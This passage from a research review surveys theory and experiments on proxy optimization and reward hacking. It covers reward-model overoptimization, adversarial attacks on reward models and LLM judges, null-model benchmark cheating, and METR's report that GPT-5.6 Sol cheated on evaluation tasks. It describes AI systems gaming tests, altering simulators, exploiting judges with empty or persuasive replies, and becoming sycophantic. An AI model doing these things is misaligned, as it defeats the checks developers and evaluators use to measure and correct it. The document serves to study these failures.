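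Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also gave a condition under which optimizing a proxy can lower true value without limit. The condition is that, for any level of true value, the feasible states that reach this level form a compact set (one that is closed and doesn't extend forever in any direction) when we ignore the features' lower limits. If this holds, then whichever features the proxy omits, optimizing it eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −10, optimizing the happiness proxy would give a total of about −5.7.

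Neth has two objections. The first is that the result depends heavily on the proviso. The happiness example meets the compactness condition, but the world that started with 2 of each comes to no harm, because beauty can't fall below zero. The second is that the condition excludes any target with a worst possible value. If things can get only so bad, every state that the available resources allow is at least as good as that worst level, and those states extend without bound once we ignore the lower limits. Yet proxies can obviously fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

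Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best state contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature, so maximizing the proxy can't produce a best state. Under *Actual Balance*, the world already contains more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and any state with only the minimum of it would be worse than the present one, so maximizing the proxy makes the world worse. Actual Balance holds for the world that starts with 3 of each feature but not for the one that starts with 2.

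These conditions are easier to accept than compactness, but they are also close to the conclusion. If optimization will remove all beauty, and a world without beauty would be worse than ours, little is left to prove. Neth also keeps a more doubtful assumption from the original model, that every feature uses resources the proxy could use. A school that cares only about test scores won't necessarily let its pupils' health decline as far as possible, because sick children do badly in tests. The results also describe only where optimization ends and not, as Neth notes, how long it takes to get there.

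### How much a safe proxy must convey

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about the target a proxy needs if a very capable agent will maximize it. In its model, rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer chooses the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be attainable, while the agent knows exactly how its environment works.

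They define catastrophe by comparing two robots. One is controlled by an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary reward function, so it might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They assume that the second is much worse on average than the first, and place their safety threshold somewhere between the two.

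Let t be the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Let b be a number slightly above the value one could expect from maximizing an arbitrary reward. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. If the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the target, where

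D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The designer needs to pick out many, because any particular one will probably be unattainable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a million alternatives.

Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The proxy rewards the agent for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could fix any one such failure once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need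 millions or billions of such descriptions.

The formula can also give smaller numbers. If t is 0.5, b is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot for a person to write down but not much for a data set. D grows only with the logarithm of 1/b, because the designer has to pick out a safe outcome, not describe it in full. It would reach a terabyte only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

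The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning how good one is reveals nothing about the others. Reward models are useful because this is false. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but still assumes that the values of different groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may stay just as small, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. But this is doubtful for broad groups. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact record of a year's electricity supply, yet be nearly certain to produce some record in which the lights stay on.

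A third theorem concerns agents with limited capability. Such an agent prefers policies with high proxy scores but is penalized for moving away from the policies that would look best to someone who knew nothing about the environment or the target. However few bits the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and optimization strength will do better than choosing a policy in ignorance. This requires a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies an ignorant designer would consider equally good differ in how well they turn out. So a proxy that carries far too little information for an unrestricted agent can still be useful to a restricted one. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right proxy or the right amount of optimization.

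### Accurate proxies that lead to disaster

Neth had pointed out that a proxy can simplify a target without leaving out any features. It can instead weight them wrongly, as U = x + 0.9y does. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies like this, along with proxies that agree with the target almost everywhere. They call a proxy catastrophic if every possible optimizer drives the expected target value to its minimum as the optimizer's power increases without limit.

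In the simplest version, there are finitely many states, and developers can guarantee that the proxy disagrees with the target on at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can meet this guarantee whenever β allows at least one error. The example given is a railway junction with two switches and so four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash.

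| Setting | Target | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Twenty switches would have over a million settings, and the developers would have to get every one right to rule out a proxy like this. If people do consider some states perfect, the proxy must be wrong about all of those as well as one terrible state, so the developers have slightly more room for error.

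The result is stronger for a continuous world. Suppose the states fill a box with any number of dimensions, and the target and the proxy are both continuous functions that range from 0 to 1. The developers choose a tolerance and a maximum probability, both above zero, and accept a proxy only if the probability that it is wrong by more than the tolerance is below the maximum. However small they make these two numbers, some catastrophic proxy will pass. Cross and colleagues construct one by starting with the target, adding a spike at its worst state that is thin enough for the test to miss, and making some other small adjustments.

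Their last version covers proxies that increase with every feature people care about. An optimizer that uses such a proxy will end up on the frontier of possible states, where raising one feature means lowering another, but it can end up anywhere on that frontier. In Neth's example, a proxy that gave beauty very little weight could still lead to a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. It could not do worse, because 4.25 is the lowest total on the frontier, whereas a world with neither feature would score 0. More generally, optimizing such a proxy can lower the target to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier is at or below that level.

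All these theorems show that some proxy that passes the test is catastrophic. The much stronger claim that every such proxy is catastrophic is false. For example, if a proxy's only error at the junction were scoring the second setting at 0.6 instead of 0.7, an optimizer would still send both trains straight ahead. Cross and colleagues emphasize that the spiked proxy isn't a natural one and that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. Estimating how likely such proxies are would require knowing how training chooses among the proxies that pass, which was also the central question in the dispute over counting arguments.

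The theorems rule out a guarantee based on average accuracy alone, since a developer would also need to know something about where the errors are.

### Planning with an imperfect world model

Even with a perfect reward, an agent can go wrong if it plans using a *world model*, a learned prediction of how the environment responds to its actions. The proxy is then a policy's value in the model, and the target is its value in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality.

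Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't extend directly to world models, because a policy's value isn't linear in the model's predictions. The 2026 paper compares the gradients of a policy's value under the model and in reality, which show how each value changes as the policy changes. If the two gradients at some policy don't point in the same direction, some small change to the policy will raise one value and lower the other. If they point in the same direction throughout an open set, the ranking of all policies must be the same under the model as in reality. This follows because a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines it everywhere. The argument therefore covers rewards as well as world models, and Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 is a special case.

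The guarantee for finite sets does not extend to world models. The paper's counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward at every step, one earns it in only one of two states, and one never earns any. Every world model ranks them in that order, so there is no imperfect model that is safe but not equivalent to reality. Someone choosing among these three policies can still pick the best one, even with a terrible model.

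As with rewards, a wrongly ranked pair may hardly matter. The paper therefore also defines a model as ε-exploitable if it prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and that the model's predicted probability for any set of next states is off by at most δ. The model is then not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor of γ, is no longer than

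H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With an error of 1% and a tolerance of one step's full reward (δ = 0.01 and ε = 1), the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps, because small errors compound as the agent plans further ahead.

The definition alone would still allow a model to rate a terrible policy slightly above all others, and an optimizer would then choose it. But the proof also shows that, within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε. The policy that the model rates highest is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

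### Existence, reachability and loss

The worst-case argument holds only if an exploit exists, a searcher can reach it, and it does serious damage. Most of these theorems prove that some kind of failure exists. Those that also prove a large loss generally assume that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum or gets arbitrarily close to it.

| Result | Existence | Reachability | Large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
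| Skalse and colleagues, sets of policies that contain an open set | Every imperfect proxy that isn't constant ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order | Not shown | Not shown |
| Skalse and colleagues, finite sets, with the 2026 correction | Some imperfect proxy that isn't constant ranks no pair in the wrong order | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Every proxy that omits features has a maximum with those features at their lowest | Assumed, in the long run | Only if their compactness condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough |
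| Neth, under Actual Balance | As above | Assumed, in the long run | The world ends up worse than it started, by an unknown amount |
| Marklund and colleagues | Every way of choosing a proxy that conveys too little information fails on average | Assumed, since the agent knows its environment and maximizes exactly | Yes, expected value falls below the safety threshold |
| Cross and colleagues | Some proxies that pass an accuracy test are catastrophic | Assumed, as power increases without limit | Yes, down to the minimum, or to the worst point on the frontier if the proxy increases with every feature |
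| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* | Every imperfect model that isn't constant ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, if the set contains an open set | Not shown | Not shown, and ruled out over short horizons |

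## Evidence from reward models

Researchers can run a search against a reward model, see how high the scores go, and read the outputs it finds, so they don't have to assume that the search reaches the proxy's highest scores.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write a reference answer to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, they also scored eight random strings and eight texts from a language model they had trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores. The training used the reward model's scores but not its parameters. They ran the search in two settings and, in an appendix, repeated the experiment on a second reward model, based on Qwen.

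| Text scored | Llama-based model, average score | Share beating the reference | Qwen-based model, average score | Share beating the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random strings | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish found by search, first setting | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish found by search, second setting | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

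The random row estimates how common exploits are among arbitrary strings. None of the 800 strings beat its reference on the Llama-based model, so the share that would is probably below 0.4%, by the same 3/n rule as before. That rule assumes independent draws, which eight strings for one prompt may not be. The true share is probably far smaller. The highest score in each set of eight averaged −2.33 and the lowest −4.16, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 if the scores are roughly normal. The average reference answer would then be more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string, too far to reach by guessing.

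The searched rows give the results of a directed search. In the second setting, nine of the attacker's 800 texts beat the reference before training and all 800 did afterwards, although exploits were as rare among possible texts as before.

Random strings beat the reference answer much more often on the Qwen-based model, 1% of the time, but these eight successes probably weren't exploits. Random strings for the same prompt usually scored within a few points of each other, and their average was well below zero, so the successes probably came from prompts where the reference answer itself scored very badly. A string can beat such an answer without the high score that would make it an exploit.

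Spot checks could easily have missed the problem. In the first setting, Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the texts. Only the complete texts averaged above +30, and even versions seven eighths as long averaged well below the reference answers.

These results establish the worst-case claim for two reward models and one kind of search. They don't show that ordinary training would have the same result. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as a model's outputs drift from what it would have written before training, but Zhang and colleagues switched this penalty off. They also designed the search to leave ordinary language, whereas a chatbot in training starts with sensible answers that already score well. If half-garbled answers score worse than sensible ones, training may never get from sensible answers to fully garbled ones.

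### The rise and fall of true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the standard experiment on less exotic searches. Gao and colleagues wanted to track the target as they optimized the proxy, but paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much. Instead of people, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimized against each small model, either by taking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

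To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the optimized model gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

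- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α mostly reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower the gold score later. Both depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, losing the whole gain can take far more sampling than reaching the peak. If the peak came at n = 100, the gain would not disappear until n was about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

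Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score that optimization could achieve, but a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, although Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no drift penalty. Adding one made the policy stop drifting sooner but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like ending training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

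The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it is itself a proxy. It was a reward model of the same general kind as the ones it was used to test, so it may make some of the same mistakes, and an answer that both overrate would count as an improvement. Even a perfect copy of the human raters would miss cases where raters prefer an answer that merely looks right. The curves may therefore understate the damage. Gao and colleagues also warned that the trends could break down once models can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

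### What later work has confirmed and changed

The rise and fall also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods adjust a chatbot on preference data without building one, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. With GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for the target, the formula had half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

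*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In a run on medical questions, the score on a separate set of questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

But an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. Khalaf and colleagues studied best-of-n sampling and similar methods, and two recent accounts describe their results differently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* says they proved that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says they found four possible patterns, which also include steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.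 The two accounts are compatible if the inevitability holds only under certain conditions. The four patterns fit the grid-world experiments better, since true reward fell in only about a fifth of those cases.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the developer learns about quality only through M comparisons between pairs. If K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model, the gain in true quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K). K limits the gain because a model that stays close to the original can't favour the good answers very strongly. M limits it because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the developer can't reliably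 pick one better than the best of those.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, taking the best of up to 8,192 answers. As they raised M from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The first two are almost indistinguishable there, but √log M fit the larger proxies better. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the peak by only about 40%.

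The theory explains why improvement stops but not why quality falls. The proxy it analyses is the best possible estimate from the comparisons, so answers with higher proxy scores are better on average. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, and quality falls because the model systematically overrates some answers.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to these errors. Generative reward models write their verdicts in words, and some reason first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that those that reason were more accurate on a fixed test set but usually worse for training a chatbot. Some partly trained reward models also did better than fully trained ones. The reason may be that, as *Chasing the Tail* (2025) proposes, the outcome of training depends on the proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers, not on its average accuracy.

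### A learned verifier and an execution check

Computer programs avoid the stand-in problem, because running a program shows whether it works. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used this to compare a search guided by a learned score with the same search guided by the target. In each of 60 tasks, a hidden program combined four operations, such as adding one or squaring, from a list of six. A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight test inputs on which it gave the right output. The *learned verifier*, which scored candidates without running them, was a simple regression fitted to 1,000 random programs for each task. Its inputs were a program's length and the operations and pairs of operations it contained.

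A single random candidate had an average true reward of 0.079. When the researchers ran every candidate and kept the best, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83 with 2,048 candidates. When they kept the candidate that the learned verifier scored highest, the true reward peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the verifier's score kept rising. The verifier's choice achieved 64% of the best candidate's true reward with 16 candidates, but only 13% with 2,048.

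A directed search, which tried 16 small changes at each step and kept the one that scored highest, went wrong sooner. It reached 0.869 when the scores came from execution. When they came from the learned verifier, the search settled within about 15 steps (some 240 candidates) on programs that the verifier overrated, and it stayed at 0.178 for the rest of its 250 steps.

The execution check is the target itself, so its success doesn't show that an imperfect proxy can withstand search. It serves as a control, showing that heavy search did no harm when the score was right. The paper calls the learned verifier's fall a collapse, but 0.10 is still slightly better than picking a candidate at random. The verifier was also deliberately crude, and these results come from a single preprint.

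The collapse did not recur in the same preprint's larger replication, for which the researchers wrote down their criteria in advance. With ten operations and about 10 billion possible programs, the crude verifier's true reward levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference that could easily be chance. With a better verifier, true reward kept rising, from 0.056 with one candidate to 0.357 with 4,096, though this was a shrinking share of what execution would have achieved. An imperfect proxy can therefore be used to choose among thousands of randomly sampled candidates without true reward collapsing, but it is unknown whether this would hold in a larger search.

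The crude verifier still did worse than random noise would explain. If scores and true rewards had been jointly normal, a verifier with a correlation of 0.5 should have delivered about half of what execution did. It delivered about a third, which suggests that it overrated particular kinds of programs that the search could find.

### Attacks in readable text

A person can easily reject gibberish, so an exploit that reads like an answer is in some ways more worrying. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker that wrote in ordinary language. They attacked three reward models near the top of an earlier version of RewardBench, with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

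Their attacker is close to a hostile agent in the sense used here. Its answers had to score above a threshold on the reward model under attack, and it was then rewarded most for scoring as low as possible on a second reward model, where low scores stood in for poor quality. The researchers compared this attacker with an optimizer, a chatbot trained against the first reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

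An attempt succeeded if the reward model preferred one answer and human judges, who didn't know where the answers came from, preferred the other.

| Reward model | Success of the attacker | Success of the over-trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each figure comes from only 50 samples, but the differences are far too large to be chance. They seem to come from the aim of the search rather than the amount, since training the attacker took about 12 hours on 16 processors, much the same as training an ordinary chatbot.

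The chatbot's 18% to 24% probably overstates how many exploits it found. An older attack, designed for other kinds of text classifiers, scored 13% to 20% on the same measure, and reward models sometimes disagree with people about ordinary answers too. In a second experiment, Bukharin and colleagues used a stricter test, which required an answer to score above average on the proxy but almost two standard deviations below average on a gold model. The attacker met this test on all 128 prompts, and the over-trained chatbot met it on 1.3% of them. Many of the chatbot's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

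The attacker's success also depended on its search for low quality. When the researchers weighted the two reward models' scores equally, its success rate on the strict test with the training prompts fell from 93% to 16%. The exploits still existed, but a search that favored neither high nor low quality mostly missed them.

The three reward models had different weaknesses. Attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. Each of these proxies can therefore be exploited, but the results give little evidence that a single attack would work on all of them.

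### Whether ordinary training finds the same exploits

The most severe failure under ordinary training comes from another experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs, using a fixed reward model's scores as the reward and a small drift penalty. They did not tell it to look for the reward model's errors. As the proxy score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, the share of real tests that its programs passed peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. By the end, it was producing fragments about 17 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

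This was one run against a reward model that the researchers had deliberately made weak so that it would fail at a scale they could run. The peak is also a misleading baseline, because a run that used the real tests as its reward fell too, from 0.687 to 0.460. Noise or unstable training must therefore account for some of the drop. It is fairer to compare the final results, which were 0.063 with the reward model and 0.460 with the real tests. The difference still shows severe damage, so a drift penalty does not guarantee safety when the proxy is this poor.

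For stronger reward models, the evidence is indirect. Researchers can train the reward model on examples from a deliberate attack, then check whether ordinary training of a chatbot against it goes better. If the attack finds only flaws that ordinary training never reaches, the repair should make no difference. When Bukharin and colleagues tried this, chatbots kept improving for two to three times as many steps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models repaired in a similar way produced chatbots that drifted less from the original model and wrote answers that a learned judge preferred.

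These results suggest that the two kinds of search find overlapping flaws. They don't prove it, because the extra examples might make a reward model score unusual text lower in general. In Bukharin and colleagues' gold-model experiment, the repair raised the chatbot's peak quality only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. The flaws their attacker found may therefore matter little until a developer trains past the peak. The repair raised the reward model's score on the ordinary benchmark only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark would have given almost no sign of the change.

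In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit a reward model's errors on coding tasks. The model also became more sycophantic (inclined to flatter users or agree with them), though they had never rewarded it for sycophancy. Learning one exploit can apparently make a model more likely to use others, so an exploit that ordinary training never reaches directly might become reachable after the model learns an easier one.

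To test directly whether ordinary training and deliberate attacks find the same exploits, researchers could take answers from successive stages of an ordinary training run, pick out those that people rate badly despite their high scores, and check whether they rely on the same errors as answers from an attack on the same reward model. None of these experiments did that. Bukharin and colleagues came closest by running both searches against the same models, but they compared how often each succeeded. A low success rate for ordinary training could mean that it finds different exploits or that it finds the same ones more slowly.

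## Evidence from learned judges, benchmark scorers and Go programs

During training, a language model can learn to exploit a judge's flaws before any researcher looks for them. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a run in which a learned judge compared a model's replies with reference answers and rewarded those it marked correct. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any solution, but the judge kept rewarding them.

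The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten replies with no useful content, using questions from five datasets. They also compared the judges with people on 500 ordinary replies. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty replies accepted, on average | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset |
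|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 0.81 | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |

A judge's agreement with people doesn't reliably predict how often it makes these errors. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B agree with people about equally well, but the Qwen model accepts empty replies more than four times as often. General-Verifier has the lowest agreement in the table and the lowest average error on empty replies. Every judge was tested on the same ten replies, so a search aimed at one judge's weaknesses could find worse errors.

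Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty replies, but its agreement with people was only 0.10. The rate of accepting empty replies rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, was low again at 7 to 14 billion, and rose at 32 and 72 billion.

Even the agreement figures can be too high if designers tune the judge on the examples they use to measure agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge that matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. An optimizer that rewrote prompts to score well with another judge learned to pack its explanations with wording that raised the score but added no substance.

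An older experiment shows that a judge can resist one kind of attack and fail against another, so testing it with only the first kind can make it look robust. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model", which gives the same reply to every question, in three benchmarks graded by GPT-4. These benchmarks rank ordinary models much as human voters do. On one of the three, AlpacaEval 2.0, replies that only tried to persuade the judge won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply designed to exploit the judge won 76.8%, and an automated search raised this to 86.5%, while the best verified score for a real model was 57.5%. The researchers did not use the benchmark's questions in their search.

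The 86.5% win rate includes a correction for the judge's preference for long answers. Without the correction, the null model's win rate was 76.9%. The correction raised the score because the model's reply was short, so a defence against one kind of gaming made another more effective.

### Training against a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-model experiment with learned judges. They used a large language model as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on examples it had graded to give scores from 0 to 9. The smaller judges agreed closely with the gold judge on ordinary answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score immediately reached 0.88, and 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that reasoned first reached 0.86 and 0.89.

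Chatbots trained against judges that did not reason eventually got close to those judges' maximum score, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a drift penalty did not prevent it. When chatbots were trained against reasoning judges, their gold scores kept rising along with the judges' scores.

That would have looked like a success if nobody had read the answers. One of the chatbots, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to get high scores without doing what the user asked, and it used the same strategy in all 100 answers the researchers inspected. The strategy earned high scores from both the training judge and the gold judge, which is the kind of shared error that using a gold model can hide. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help.

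The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 graded, the chatbot beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39%, though a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86%. Chatbots trained from two other base models did not match the first one's results, so the outcome depends on the model being trained as well as the judge.

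An exact verifier avoids the risk that the gold standard shares the proxy's errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model against each of seven deliberately degraded versions of an exact verifier, while the exact one scored every output. In every replication run, training against one version that gave credit too easily led to a lower true reward than training against the exact verifier, though the difference was not statistically significant in every run. A second verifier with the same bias but a different design lowered the true reward more.

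Better judges reduce exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge decided whether answers to medical and science questions met each criterion in a rubric. The researchers compared two judges, one strong and one weak, against a panel of three leading models. On ordinary answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, and the weak one on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

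During training, the researchers measured how often the whole panel rejected the credit an answer had just begun to receive on a criterion. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it ranged from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. Their figures for the weak judge are good evidence of exploitation, because the share of wrong credits grew as training went on. The figures for the strong judge are harder to interpret, because it may have been making only its usual errors. On ordinary medical answers, it wrongly gave credit in 4.8% of all its decisions. The untrained model met roughly 30% of the criteria, so about 16% of the credits it received would already have been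 wrong. Credits gained during training also probably include many borderline cases, on which any judge makes more mistakes.

The rubric could still fail when the judge applied it well. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving things out.

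### Which exploits training finds

Training won't necessarily find the exploit that a judge accepts most often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying how often the model in training produces a flawed reply by how often the judge accepts it, a product they call *exposure*. Suppose training generates 256 replies per step. A flaw that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. One that appears in 0.5% and passes 90% of the time is rewarded about once, so training should exploit the first flaw sooner.

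They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges, with 14 known kinds of flawed reply. Six of the judges were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers. The model exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. One judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in one of three.

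All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The model rarely earned a reward legitimately on these, so an accepted exploit stood out and changed the model about 2.6 times as much as it would have on easy problems. The same exploit was available on easy problems, but the search did not favour it there.

To get any exploitation, however, the researchers had to plant the flawed replies in the model's earlier training data. Among 174,760 replies from the original model, only 19 contained any of the 14 flaws. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the model would have earned about 0.03 rewards per step. In the main runs, exploitation took off only after at least 234 rewards, which would take about 8,000 steps at that rate, and each run lasted 300. (Early rewards could make a flaw more common and shorten the wait.)

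These results partly answer whether ordinary training finds the same exploits as a deliberate attack. It can find the ones the model already produces fairly often, but may take far too long to find the rest. This evidence comes from one small model, though, and Zhao and colleagues do not report planting anything in the run that collapsed.

### Benchmark scores that depend on cheating

An AI system can also exploit a benchmark's scorer while taking the test. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

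METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or does something the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
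| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 16-hour tasks are then beyond its time horizon, exactly at it, or within it, although the model's behavior is the same in all three cases.

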